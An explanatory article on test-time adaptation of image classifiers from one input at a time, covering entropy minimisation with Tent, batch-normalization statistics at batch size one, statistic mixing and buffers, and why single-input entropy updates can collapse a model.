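# Single-sample test-time adaptation: updating a deployed classifier from one input at a time

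## Adapting a deployed classifier without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model while it is in use, using only unlabelled inputs, so that it can handle data unlike its training data. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that gives each picture a probability for every class on a fixed list. Engineers ordinarily train such a network once and freeze its weights before deploying it. With test-time adaptation, the weights keep changing after deployment, even though the system receives no information about which predictions were right.

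In the single-sample case, inputs arrive one at a time, and each may trigger an update. *REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Apple, gives the example of a person taking pictures with a phone on a rainy day. An app that recognises objects has to classify each photo as the user takes it, and at first it has only a few photos from which to learn about the rain.

A larger batch would give the app more data to adapt to. *The Golden Subspace* (2026), which introduces a method for streams of changing data, recommends batches of at least 16 to 32 inputs where computing resources allow. The app cannot wait for a batch before predicting, because the user wants an answer at once. It could predict immediately and store the photos until it has 32 to adapt to, but Seto and colleagues note that privacy or limited storage may prevent a device from keeping its inputs. The user may also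 take too few photos to fill a batch, such as five before the rain stops.

### Distribution shift and the online loop

The rain is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y in training and in use. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish two pure forms. In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same, as when rain alters the pixels in an image of a dog but not the correct label. In label shift, the class proportions p(y) change but p(x | y) stays the same, as when the user walks into a dog show. Real deployments often combine the two.

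The source model is the classifier as it was at the end of training. When left unchanged, it is called the frozen model, and it is the baseline that any adaptation has to beat. An online adaptation method starts with the source model and updates it after each input. The model outputs class probabilities for the input, and the app reports the most probable class. The method then computes a loss from those probabilities, without a true label, and takes a small gradient step on some of the weights. It keeps the new weights for the next input.

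One way to build such a loss is to train on a pseudo-label, which is the model's own predicted class treated as though a person had supplied it. Liang, He and Tan (2023) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* that pseudo-labels are inevitably inaccurate under shift. This is the root difficulty of the field, because the shift that makes adaptation worth attempting also degrades the only supervision available.

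The loop is one of three arrangements that Liang and colleagues count as test-time adaptation. In the second, a method collects the entire test set and passes over it many times before predicting anything. In the third, it adapts to each batch separately and carries nothing over to the next. When the batch is a single input, they call this "test-time instance adaptation".

### Entropy and the Tent recipe

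The most common unlabelled loss is entropy, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability. For a prediction p over K classes,

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when all K classes have equal probability, which for 1,000 classes is about 6.91. Suppose a three-class model gives a photo 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for fox. The three −p ln p terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, so the entropy H is 0.80 out of a possible ln 3 ≈ 1.10. An update that moves the prediction to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 lowers H to 0.39. The formula doesn't use the true class, so if the animal is a cat, the same update lowers the entropy by the same amount and makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

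*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts a classifier during use by minimizing only the entropy of its predictions. The paper supports this choice with experiments on artificially corrupted images, in which lower-entropy predictions were wrong less often and heavier corruption came with higher entropy. Across 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, the change in entropy correlated positively but weakly with the change in true loss (rank correlation 0.22).

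Tent adapts a network through its normalization layers, which most deep networks have. These layers standardize each feature, x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, and then rescale it, x′ = γx̄ + β. The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from data, while the scale γ and offset β, called the affine parameters, are learned weights. Tent replaces the μ and σ from training with estimates from each test batch. It then takes one gradient step to reduce the entropy of its predictions on the batch, changing only γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. When Wang and colleagues let all the weights change, the adapted model never improved on the source model. By default, Tent predicts before it updates, so each input benefits from the updates made on earlier inputs but not from its own.

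With batches of 64, Tent reduced the error on ImageNet-C, a large benchmark of corrupted images, to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating μ and σ alone. But a digit classifier trained on handwriting and tested on photographed house numbers did worse with Tent, with an error of 79.8% compared with 71.3% when frozen.

Tent's developers did not propose it for single inputs, writing that entropy "cannot update episodically on one point at a time". Minimizing the entropy of a lone prediction has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the class that is already most likely. Tent avoids this by optimizing many predictions at once over shared parameters, but with a batch size of one, each step loses that protection. Batch normalization, the kind of layer Tent started from, must also compute its mean and variance from a single image.

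### ImageNet-C and three difficult streams

Most measurements of adaptation use ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built it by applying 15 algorithmic corruptions to the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog, brightness), and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each has five severity levels, so there are 75 corrupted versions of the set. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for small images in 10 and 100 classes. Experimenters know the true label of every corrupted image, so they can easily score an adapting model against a frozen copy on the same inputs.

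Rain is not among the benchmark's 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich imitate rain or mud on the lens only in "spatter", an extra corruption they supplied for validating models. The benchmark therefore tests the phone example only indirectly, using fog and snow in place of rain.

Papers on adaptation mostly report results at the highest corruption severity, level 5, where frozen models do badly. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified about 76% of clean pictures correctly. At severity 5, a frozen ResNet-50 classified only 18.0% correctly on average, according to *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Its accuracy ranged from 58.9% under changed brightness to 1.9% under impulse noise.

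The same paper set out the conditions under which adaptation becomes hard. Earlier experiments had mostly fed the model shuffled pictures, with one type of corruption at a time, in comfortable batches. Niu and colleagues argued that real use breaks each of those assumptions, and they built a test for each:

- Small batches, down to a single input per update.
- Mixed shifts, for which they pooled all 15 corruptions into one stream of 750,000 pictures.
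- Changing class proportions. They divided a stream into 1,000 steps, one per class, and at each step drew 100 pictures with that step's class more probable than any other. The ratio of the two probabilities sets the difficulty. At 1 the classes are balanced throughout; at infinity the stream is class-ordered, and the inputs of each class arrive together.

The harm from each condition depends on the network. On a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, Tent was far less accurate than the frozen model in all three tests. A vision transformer, which normalizes within each input, was 29.9% accurate when frozen. Tent raised its accuracy to 47.7% on single inputs and 47.3% on the class-ordered stream, but lowered it to 16.5% on the mixed stream.

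These experiments varied one condition at a time, and the mixed and class-ordered streams used batches of 64. The phone user's stream would combine all three conditions, since photos come singly, several in a row show the same subject, and the weather changes between them. Success under each condition alone is therefore limited evidence that a method would work on such a stream.

### When the weights go back

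A second choice is how long an update lasts. In their 2026 survey, Niu and colleagues treat this as independent of batch size, which determines the evidence that goes into an update. Most of the experiments use one of three protocols.

A method with a per-input reset restores the source weights after every prediction. The order of the inputs therefore does not affect its predictions, and no update, good or bad, carries over to the next input. MEMO, which adapts to many altered copies of one image before classifying it, works this way.

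Under a per-corruption reset, the experimenter restores the source weights only when the test moves to a new type of corruption, so the model accumulates updates over as many as 50,000 images with the same corruption. This is convenient for comparing corruptions, but it assumes that someone knows when the corruption changes. That information isn't available to a classifier running on a phone when, for example, rain turns to fog.

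In a continual stream, the input distribution shifts several times and nothing outside the method resets the model. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) tests models on a sequence of all 15 corruptions at severity 5, without marking where one ends and the next begins. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) reports results both with a reset before each new corruption and with no resets, which it calls "lifelong" adaptation.

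Researchers use the word "episodic" for two of these protocols. Seto and colleagues use it for a reset after each batch, which at batch size one means a reset after each input. *SloMo-Fast* uses it for a reset at each new domain. An "episodic" result may therefore describe a model that is reset after every image or one that has kept tens of thousands of updates. Wang and colleagues used the word in the first sense when they adapted Tent to single images, in a task that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. Each image in that task supplies many predictions and so serves as its own batch, whereas a classifier makes only one prediction per image.

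When the weights carry over from one input to the next, a batch size of one limits the evidence behind each update but not the total evidence the model gathers over time. A run over 50,000 images can make 50,000 updates, each affecting all later predictions. The steps are correspondingly small. For Tent on the vision transformer, Niu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 at batch size 64 and divided it by 64 for single inputs, so 64 single steps would move the weights roughly as far as one batch step if the gradients stayed the same. The gradients change slightly because each update alters the weights used for the next prediction, and an unhelpful image affects those weights before the other 63 can offset it.

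### What counts as safe

A frozen model cannot drift and needs no extra computation. The benefits of adaptation must outweigh these advantages, so an adapting classifier counts as safe here only if it meets four conditions.

The adapted classifier must be at least as accurate as the frozen model on every stream. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed their benchmark to measure average performance over corruptions, which can hide losses on individual ones. In the single-input test above, Tent raised the vision transformer's average accuracy from 29.9% to 47.7%, but lowered its accuracy on frost from 26.5% to 16.9% and on shot noise from 6.7% to 1.0%.

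The adapted classifier must not collapse, which means coming to assign nearly every input to one or a few classes. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses "model collapse" more broadly, for any accuracy below the source model's. Distinguishing the narrower sense is useful because accuracy alone can miss this kind of collapse. For example, a model that labels every input "dog" has perfect accuracy during the dog section of a stream sorted by class.

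An adapted classifier must recover when a shift ends. After rain stops, for example, it should handle ordinary photos about as well as it did before. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) measures this by reporting the error on clean images after the stream ends. In one of its tests, the same 50 classes dominated ImageNet-C for five consecutive passes. With batches of two, the smallest size in that test, the average error was 49.2% during the stream and the clean error afterwards was 20.3%. The model did not collapse in three runs.

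Finally, results must vary little between runs. The same method can succeed when pictures arrive in one order and fail when the same pictures arrive in another, and a deployed model gets only one order. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) repeated its test on ImageNet-C fog a hundred times. Recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of the runs, while the method it proposes never collapsed. Three runs are common in this literature but can easily miss such failures. A method that collapses in one run out of five has about a one in two chance of completing three runs without a collapse (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and almost no chance of completing a hundred.

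## Normalization statistics from a single input

Most later methods for batch-norm networks re-estimate the mean and variance from test data, as Tent does in its first step. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) attributes most of their gain to this step. At batch size one, however, it can ruin a classifier's accuracy before entropy minimization begins.

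### Batch normalization with a batch of one

A convolutional layer turns an image into a set of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that record how strongly one pattern, such as fur, appears at each position. For a batch of B images and a grid of H × W positions, batch normalization computes a mean and a variance for each channel:

μ = Σ z / (BHW)

σ² = Σ (z − μ)² / (BHW)

A batch normalization layer computes each channel's mean and variance over every position in every image in the batch. It standardizes each value with this mean and variance, then applies γ and β. During training, the network uses the current batch's statistics and keeps a running average of them. The frozen model uses that stored average, called the source statistics, to normalize every input.

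A fully connected layer has no spatial positions, so H and W are both 1, and a batch of one gives each feature a single value. The mean equals that value and the variance is 0. Subtracting the mean leaves 0 for every feature (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), so the normalization layer outputs β whatever the input was.

A convolutional layer still has H × W values per channel, but they all come from one photo. Suppose the fur channel has two positions and the source data consist of two photos. A photo of a dog gives the values 6 and 8, and a photo of an empty street gives 0 and 2, so the source mean is 4 and the source variance is 10. Rain then adds 2 to every value.

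| Photos and statistics | Dog photo after normalization | Street photo after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Dry photos, source statistics | 0.63, 1.26 | −1.26, −0.63 |
| Rainy photos, source statistics | 1.26, 1.90 | −0.63, 0 |
| Rainy photos, statistics of both together | 0.63, 1.26 | −1.26, −0.63 |
| Rainy photos, statistics of each alone | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

With source statistics, rain makes both photos look furrier than they are. Statistics from the two rainy photos together cancel the effect of the rain exactly and preserve the difference between dog and street. Statistics from each photo alone also cancel the effect of the rain, but they remove the difference between dog and street as well. Both photos then have the same average in this channel, and only the variation between positions within each photo remains.

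Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, measured how quickly this problem grows as batches shrink. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, their frozen network had an error of 18.3%. Using only test-batch statistics lowered the error to 14.5% with batches of 200 and 17.1% with batches of 16, but raised it to 26.3% with four inputs, 35.7% with two and 90.0% with one. Giving every picture the same label would also produce a 90.0% error, because the dataset has ten equally common classes.

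The damage varies between networks. In *SITA*, Khurana, Paul and colleagues (2021) tested single-image statistics on a different network, whose CIFAR-10-C accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 55.8%. On ImageNet-C, however, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 0.3%.

### Mixing source and test statistics

The simplest repair keeps most of the weight on the source statistics. If α is the weight on the test statistics, and the subscript s marks the source, the mixture is

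μ̃ = αμ + (1 − α)μₛ

σ̃² = ασ² + (1 − α)σₛ² + α(1 − α)(μ − μₛ)²

The last term accounts for the distance between the two means. Lim and colleagues include it, while Khurana and colleagues mix only the two variances.

With α = 0.1, the rainy dog photo (mean 9, variance 1) gives a mixed mean of 4.5 and a mixed variance of 11.35. Its values become 1.04 and 1.63, closer to the dry 0.63 and 1.26 than the frozen model's 1.26 and 1.90. The same formula fails on the street photo, whose mean of 3 is below the source mean of 4 even though rain has raised every value in it. Mixing therefore lowers the mean to 3.9 when it should rise, and the values end up slightly further from the dry ones than the frozen model's. It is impossible to tell from a single image how much of its mean comes from the weather and how much from its content.

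A short calculation gives the best weight for estimating a channel's mean. Let Δ be the amount by which the shift moves the mean, and v the variance of that mean from one image to another. With n independent images, the expected squared error of the mixture is

(1 − α)²Δ² + α²v/n

The left-hand term is the part of the shift that the mixture does not correct, and the right-hand term is noise from having few images. The error is smallest when α = n/(n + N), where N = v/Δ².

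Schneider and colleagues' 2020 method, which Lim and colleagues used as a baseline, uses this form to set the weight from the sample count, with N chosen by experiment. For single inputs, N is 16, so α is 1/17, or about 0.06. In the calculation above, this weight would be ideal if the typical variation between images were four times the shift. No single N suits every corruption, and for clean images, where Δ is 0, the best weight on the test statistics is zero.

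Lim and colleagues compared several weightings at batch size one, averaging the error over the 15 corruptions at severity 5:

| Statistics | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only (frozen model) | 18.3 | 46.8 | 93.3 |
| Single input only | 90.0 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Mixed, weight from sample count | 16.1 | 44.0 | 91.1 |
| Mixed, α = 0.1 throughout | 15.5 | 45.6 | 90.5 |
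| Mixed, learned weights (TTN) | 18.0 | 57.7 | 88.5 |

Small fixed weights beat the frozen model on all three benchmarks, but by only one to three points on average. The frozen ResNet-50 here has a much higher ImageNet-C error than the 82.0% that Niu and colleagues measured, so these figures are comparable only with each other.

Lim and colleagues propose TTN, which learns a separate α for every channel in every layer. After ordinary training, they pass source images and altered copies through the network and compare the gradients of γ and β for each pair. Channels whose gradients differ most start with a high α. They then train only the α values, on altered source images with their true labels, and penalize changes from the starting values. The learned α values are higher in early layers than in deep ones, which fits earlier findings that early layers carry more of an image's style and deep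 layers more of its content. TTN needs labelled source data before deployment but no gradient steps afterwards.

TTN's weights suit large batches because Lim and colleagues trained them on batches of 200 for the CIFAR networks. The average weight α on CIFAR-10 was about 0.4, far too high for one image. Multiplying all the weights by 0.4 cut the single-input error from 18.0% to 15.2%, but raised the error at batch size 200 from 11.7% to 13.2%. On CIFAR-100-C, unscaled TTN was 11 points worse than the frozen model at batch size one. It also fails the safety test on clean CIFAR-10 images, where its error was 10.0%, about double the frozen model's 4.9%.

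Larger batches reduce the noise, but re-estimation can still lower accuracy on nearly clean images. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested re-estimation with batches of 200 on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. Re-estimation raised accuracy by 12.2 points on average but lowered it in a few mild conditions, such as slight fog or changed brightness, where the frozen network was already at least 90% accurate.

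Mixing remains part of current methods for small batches. In *SPeaR*, Dip and Etemad (2026) leave the trained weights unchanged, learn small scale-and-shift modules between stages of the network, and mix source and batch statistics in the normalization layers. With batches of four on ImageNet-C, their method's error was 65.9%, compared with 80.8% for the frozen ResNet-50. Four of the seven older methods they tested did worse than the frozen model. Removing the mixing from one version of their method raised its error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 9.2% to 20.2%. The smallest batch in their main comparison was four, so these results do not establish how the method would do on single inputs.

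### Estimating from copies and earlier inputs

AugBN, a method from Khurana and colleagues, enlarges the batch to three by adding two copies of the image, altered by rotation, flipping and recolouring. When computing the mean and variance, it gives the original half the weight and splits the rest between the copies. It then mixes the result with the source statistics, using α = 0.3 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.1 on ImageNet-C. AugBN returns to the source model after each prediction, so mixed weather and class order cannot affect it.

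On CIFAR-10-C, AugBN reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for sample-count mixing and 61.4% for the frozen model. On ImageNet-C, the copies added little, with 25.0% for AugBN, 24.5% for sample-count mixing and 20.5% for the frozen model. Every copy of a dog photo contains the same dog, so copies cannot provide information about other rainy photos. Khurana and colleagues acknowledge that the copies are not independent samples and that the noise may not fall in proportion to their number.

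The best α also differs between clean and corrupted images. To avoid choosing one in advance, Khurana and colleagues run eight values in parallel, keep the three whose predictions have the lowest entropy, and take a majority vote. This raised accuracy to 73.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 25.5% on ImageNet-C. Because the method uses low entropy as a sign of correctness, confidently wrong predictions can decide the vote.

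A moving average draws on real earlier inputs without storing them. Su, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, update the mean after batch i as

μᵢ = m · μ(current batch) + (1 − m) · μᵢ₋₁

and update the variance in the same way. They count an earlier batch as effective while its weight is more than a tenth of the newest batch's. At batch size one, m = 0.1 gives an effective window of 21 inputs and m = 0.01 gives 229. A long window is steadier but slow. After five photos in the rain, the rainy photos make up 41% of the average at m = 0.1 and only 5% at m = 0.01.

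Su and colleagues argue that small batches give misleading normalization statistics mainly because they contain too few classes. They calculate that a CIFAR-10 batch of 128 contains 9.34 classes on average and a batch of two contains 1.82. Their formula treats every possible set of class counts as equally likely. Independent draws would give almost exactly 10 and 1.90, so the large difference between the two batch sizes remains. A single input has only one class, and a moving average includes other classes only if they appear in the stream.

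Averaging variances creates a further error at batch size one. In the rainy example, the two photos have means of 9 and 3, which average to the correct value of 6. Each photo has a variance of 1, so the average variance is also 1, but the variance of all four values is 10. The missing 9 is the variance between the photos' means, which can't be computed from either photo alone. A layer using the average would divide by a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3.16 and make the features about three times too large. Su and colleagues mix source statistics back in, which can offset some of this error.

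The benefit of a moving average also depends on whether recent inputs resemble the next one. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes MixNorm as estimating statistics for each input and refining them with a moving average from earlier inputs. In Lim and colleagues' comparison, MixNorm's error on CIFAR-10-C with single inputs was 15.1% when each corruption came separately, but 18.8% when the corruptions were mixed, slightly above the frozen model's 18.3%.

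Starting near the source statistics and moving away gradually can limit the early risk. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) does this for a classifier that recognises hand gestures from muscle signals. The classifier weights the test statistics according to how much test data has accumulated and updates them after each prediction.

A sliding buffer keeps the recent inputs themselves, so it captures the variance between them as well as within them. Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022), in *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, store the last b inputs and pass the whole buffer through the network to classify the newest one. They tested this first with re-estimated statistics alone:

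| Statistics | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | DomainNet-126 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only (frozen model) | 82.0 | 63.8 | 45.3 |
| Buffer of 8 | 74.6 | 64.7 | 49.7 |
| Buffer of 16 | 71.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 |
| Buffer of 32 | 69.3 | 60.7 | 43.4 |

A buffer of eight helped on artificial corruptions but did worse than no adaptation on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and on DomainNet-126, which spans photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. A buffer that is large enough for ImageNet-C may therefore be too small for other shifts.

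The full Robust Mean Teacher method also trains the network's weights, partly by matching its predictions to those of a slowly changing copy of itself. With a buffer of eight, it beat the frozen model on all three benchmarks, with errors of 72.0%, 59.7% and 43.7%. It updates the statistics as each input arrives, but updates the weights only once every b inputs because consecutive buffers share all but one image. It also uses source images for a warm-up before deployment.

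A buffer of 32 multiplies the number of images in each forward pass by 32 and requires the device to keep recent photos, which privacy rules may forbid. Its statistics also reflect any imbalance in the stream. When Lim and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10-C by class and used batches of 16, the error with batch statistics rose from 17.1% to 77.7%. A buffer filled with 16 photos of the same dog would have a similar bias.

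### Layers that need no batch

Group normalization and layer normalization compute their statistics within each input, both in training and at test time. Group normalization divides an image's channels into groups and takes the mean and variance over all kHW values in each group of k channels. In a vision transformer, layer normalization takes the mean and variance over the features of each token, a vector that represents a patch of the image. Neither layer stores source statistics, and the other images in a batch do not affect its output.

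These layers also remove information about the overall level of the features, but differences between channels remain because several channels share one mean. Suppose a sky channel joins the fur channel in one group. In the dry dog photo, fur has the values 6 and 8 and sky has 0 and 2. The group's mean is 4 and its variance is 10, so fur becomes 0.63 and 1.26 while sky becomes −1.26 and −0.63. The two channels swap values in the street photo, so the network can still distinguish the photos. Normalization cancels the effect of rain that adds 2 to both channels, but not the effect of rain that changes only the fur channel.

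Engineers have to choose such a layer before training, because swapping it into a trained batch-norm network would give the later layers features on a scale they weren't trained on.

Niu and colleagues ran Tent on three publicly available networks with different normalization layers. On ImageNet-C at severity 5 and batch size one, the average accuracies were:

| Network | Normalization | Frozen accuracy (%) | Accuracy with Tent (%) |
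|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Batch | 18.0 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Group | 30.6 | 21.5 |
| ViT-Base | Layer | 29.9 | 47.7 |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy. Group normalization prevented a drop to that level, but Tent still lowered accuracy on 11 of the 15 corruptions. Accuracy on fog fell from 33.6% to 1.4%, while accuracy on pixelated images rose from 28.4% to 49.2%. Tent raised the layer-norm transformer's accuracy on every corruption except shot noise and frost. The transformer differs from the ResNets in much more than its normalization, so the table does not isolate the effect of layer normalization.

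Small batches do not explain the group-norm failure. In another of Niu and colleagues' experiments, with balanced classes and severe Gaussian noise, Tent worked well on the batch-norm ResNet but did worse than the frozen model on the group-norm version.

*MixTTA* (Jung, Kim and Lee, 2026) also found that batch size did not determine whether Tent failed, in this case with a layer-norm transformer. On ImageNet-C, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy from 31.6% to 51.0% on single inputs and to 51.2% in the standard setting, which uses larger batches. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings of the 1,000 classes, Tent lowered accuracy from 18.2% to 6.1% on single inputs and to 8.8% in the standard setting.

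The same problem appears in a batch-norm network after its statistics are repaired. On ImageNet-C at batch size one, adding Tent to TTN raised the error from 88.5% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-100-C, with no reset between corruptions, it raised the error from 57.7% to 80.6%, even though Lim and colleagues accumulated gradients from 200 inputs before each update. Choosing a different normalization layer can therefore remove the failure caused by single-input statistics, but not the one caused by entropy minimization, in which inputs with large gradients can push the model towards predicting a single class.

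## Why entropy updates from single inputs are noisy and can collapse

When photos arrive one at a time, a lower learning rate limits how much each misleading photo damages the weights, but it also slows adaptation. Even then, the model can still end up giving every photo the same label.

### The effect of one entropy step

A classifier's last layer gives each class j a score zⱼ, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

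pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Raising zⱼ changes the probability of each class k at the rate

∂pₖ/∂zⱼ = pₖ(δₖⱼ − pⱼ)

where δₖⱼ is 1 if k and j are the same class and 0 otherwise. Applying the chain rule to H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ gives

∂H/∂zⱼ = −Σₖ (ln pₖ + 1) pₖ(δₖⱼ − pⱼ)

The +1 drops out because the changes in probability sum to zero. This leaves −pⱼ ln pⱼ from class j itself and pⱼ Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, which equals −pⱼH, from the sum over all classes. The gradient is therefore

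∂H/∂zⱼ = −pⱼ(ln pⱼ + H)

The earlier photo had probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for fox, which give an entropy H of 0.80. The table compares the gradient of this entropy with the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss for training with true labels.

| Class | Probability | Entropy gradient | Cross-entropy gradient if the photo shows a dog | Cross-entropy gradient if it shows a cat |
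|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.7 | −0.31 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cat | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Fox | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so an entropy step raises the dog logit and lowers the other two. If the photo shows a dog, the true label would have produced almost the same step. If it shows a cat, the true label would have produced a roughly opposite step. An entropy step of size 1 on the logits changes the probabilities to 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07, which raises the cross-entropy for a cat from 1.61 to 1.96.

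By this formula, an entropy step raises the logit of every class whose probability is above e^(−H), here 0.45. This always includes the leading class, unless all the probabilities are equal and the gradient is zero. Under severe corruption, the leading class is usually wrong. The frozen group-norm ResNet-50 correctly classifies 18.0% of images with severe Gaussian noise, so at the start more than four in five entropy steps reinforce a wrong prediction.

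The gradient also shrinks as a prediction approaches certainty. For the leading class it is −0.31 at a probability of 0.7, −0.26 at 0.9 and −0.05 at 0.99. The last two values assume that the other two classes share the remaining probability equally. The weight update also depends on how strongly each weight influences the logits, which varies between images, so two photos with the same probabilities can move the weights by very different amounts.

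### Averaging, learning rates and speed

Let σ² be the variance of the weight gradient from one input, meaning its expected squared distance from the average gradient over the stream. Averaging the gradients of B independent inputs reduces this variance to σ²/B. Compared with using a single input, averaging over 64 divides the variance by 64 and the typical error by 8.

Averaging over a batch reduces noise less when the gradients are positively correlated. If each gradient has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the average of B gradients has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/B], which never falls below ρσ². Sixty-four photos of the same dog would therefore give a much noisier estimate of the right update than 64 photos of different things.

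With single inputs, a smaller learning rate replaces averaging within a batch with averaging over time. If σ is the standard deviation of the gradient from one input, the random error in one step on a batch of 64 at learning rate η moves the weights by about ησ/8. Sixty-four single-input steps at the same rate would produce a random movement of about 8ησ, and lowering the rate to η/64 brings it back to ησ/8. The lower rate also shrinks the useful movement by a factor of 64, so each image contributes no more information than before, but the weights stay close to their starting point while the evidence accumulates.

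Niu and colleagues scaled their learning rates this way because they found that entropy minimization is sensitive to the learning rate and often fails when the rate is fixed. The table gives their rates for Tent and for their own method, SAR, which skips uncertain inputs and takes sharpness-aware steps.

| Network | Method | Rate with batches of 64 | Rate with single inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Tent | 0.00025 | 0.00025/32 ≈ 0.000008 |
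| ResNet-50 | SAR | 0.00025 | 0.00025/16 ≈ 0.000016 |
| ViT-Base | Tent | 0.001 | 0.001/64 ≈ 0.000016 |
| ViT-Base | SAR | 0.001 | 0.001/32 ≈ 0.000031 |

For single inputs, Niu and colleagues divided Tent's learning rate on a ResNet by 32 because they used the same rate for batches of 32 and 64. Their single-input runs therefore moved the ResNet's parameters about twice as far per image as their runs with batches of 64.

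The optimizer also used a momentum of 0.9, which adds 90% of the previous step's direction to each new gradient. For independent inputs, this reduces the relative variance about as much as averaging 19 gradients. However, each gradient's total effect is ten times its immediate one, because it carries over into later steps, so a single misleading photo keeps changing the weights well after the model has classified it.

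Small steps make adaptation slow. Seto and colleagues used three entropy-based methods that skip or down-weight unreliable inputs to adapt a group-norm ResNet-50 to severe Gaussian noise one image at a time, then tested it on 10,000 held-out images. The frozen model was 17.7% accurate. The adapted models reached only 17.8% to 18.2% after 1,024 images and 21.4% to 25.2% after 20,000. Skipping inputs explains part of the delay, but a phone user who takes five photos in the rain could expect essentially no benefit from updates this small.

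Seto and colleagues also argue that, when steps are small, having few inputs in total limits what the optimization can achieve, but having few per update does not. Larger batches can even be a disadvantage, because they leave fewer updates for the same number of images. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiments on CIFAR-10-C, Tent's average accuracy was 83.8% with batches of 32, 85.1% with 128 and 84.8% with 512, while accuracy from re-estimated normalization statistics alone kept rising with batch size. Fewer updates would explain the difference, but Guha Majumdar and Saha did not test this by varying the number of gradient steps separately.

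### What happens during a collapse

Reducing the learning rate does not reliably prevent collapse. With the reduced rate and single inputs, Tent lowered the group-norm ResNet's accuracy on severe Gaussian noise from 18.0% to 2.5%.

To see how this failure develops, Niu and colleagues ran Tent on the same network and type of noise, with the images shuffled. They recorded each predicted class and the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient across the weights being trained. At severity 5, the predictions drifted towards a single class even though the true classes remained varied. The gradient norm jumped as the collapse began, then fell to almost zero. At severity 3, the predictions stayed varied and the norm remained stable.

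The entropy formula explains the fall to almost zero. Once the model assigns nearly all the probability to one class, every logit gradient is close to zero, whether or not the class is correct. If the class is wrong, the model has almost no gradient to help it recover. A small gradient can therefore indicate either successful adaptation or complete collapse.

In this network, the collapse began after about 120 batches, or about 7,700 of the 50,000 images at the paper's usual batch size of 64. A short trial could easily end before the collapse begins.

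Severity alone does not determine the outcome. These are Tent's results with single inputs in four of Niu and colleagues' tests:

| Network and corruption | Frozen, severity 3 (%) | Tent, severity 3 (%) | Frozen, severity 5 (%) | Tent, severity 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (group norm), Gaussian noise | 54.5 | 58.8 | 18.0 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 (group norm), frost | 54.0 | 38.8 | 47.3 | 23.0 |
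| ViT-Base, Gaussian noise | 51.6 | 67.1 | 9.5 | 42.2 |
| ViT-Base, shot noise | 46.9 | 66.2 | 6.7 | 1.0 |

The vision transformer started with similarly low accuracy on severe Gaussian noise and severe shot noise, but Tent helped greatly with one and failed on the other. Tent damaged the ResNet on frost even at severity 3. Niu and colleagues also report that the ResNet collapsed at severity 3 on their mixed stream.

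Severe corruption does not always lead to collapse either. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent through 256 batches of six corruptions at severity 5 without resetting. Its accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% when the noise returned. Their batch-norm network had only ten classes and received batches of images, so its task was much easier than adapting to ImageNet-C from single inputs.

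Seto and colleagues observed collapse at batch size one on CIFAR-10-C, using a smaller ResNet with group normalization. They tested both Tent and a version of MEMO that keeps its updates. Some early images had high losses, and both models soon predicted the same class for every input. They used each method's standard settings, which were not chosen for lasting updates from single inputs, so overly large steps may have contributed. Niu and colleagues' results with reduced learning rates show that step size cannot be the whole explanation.

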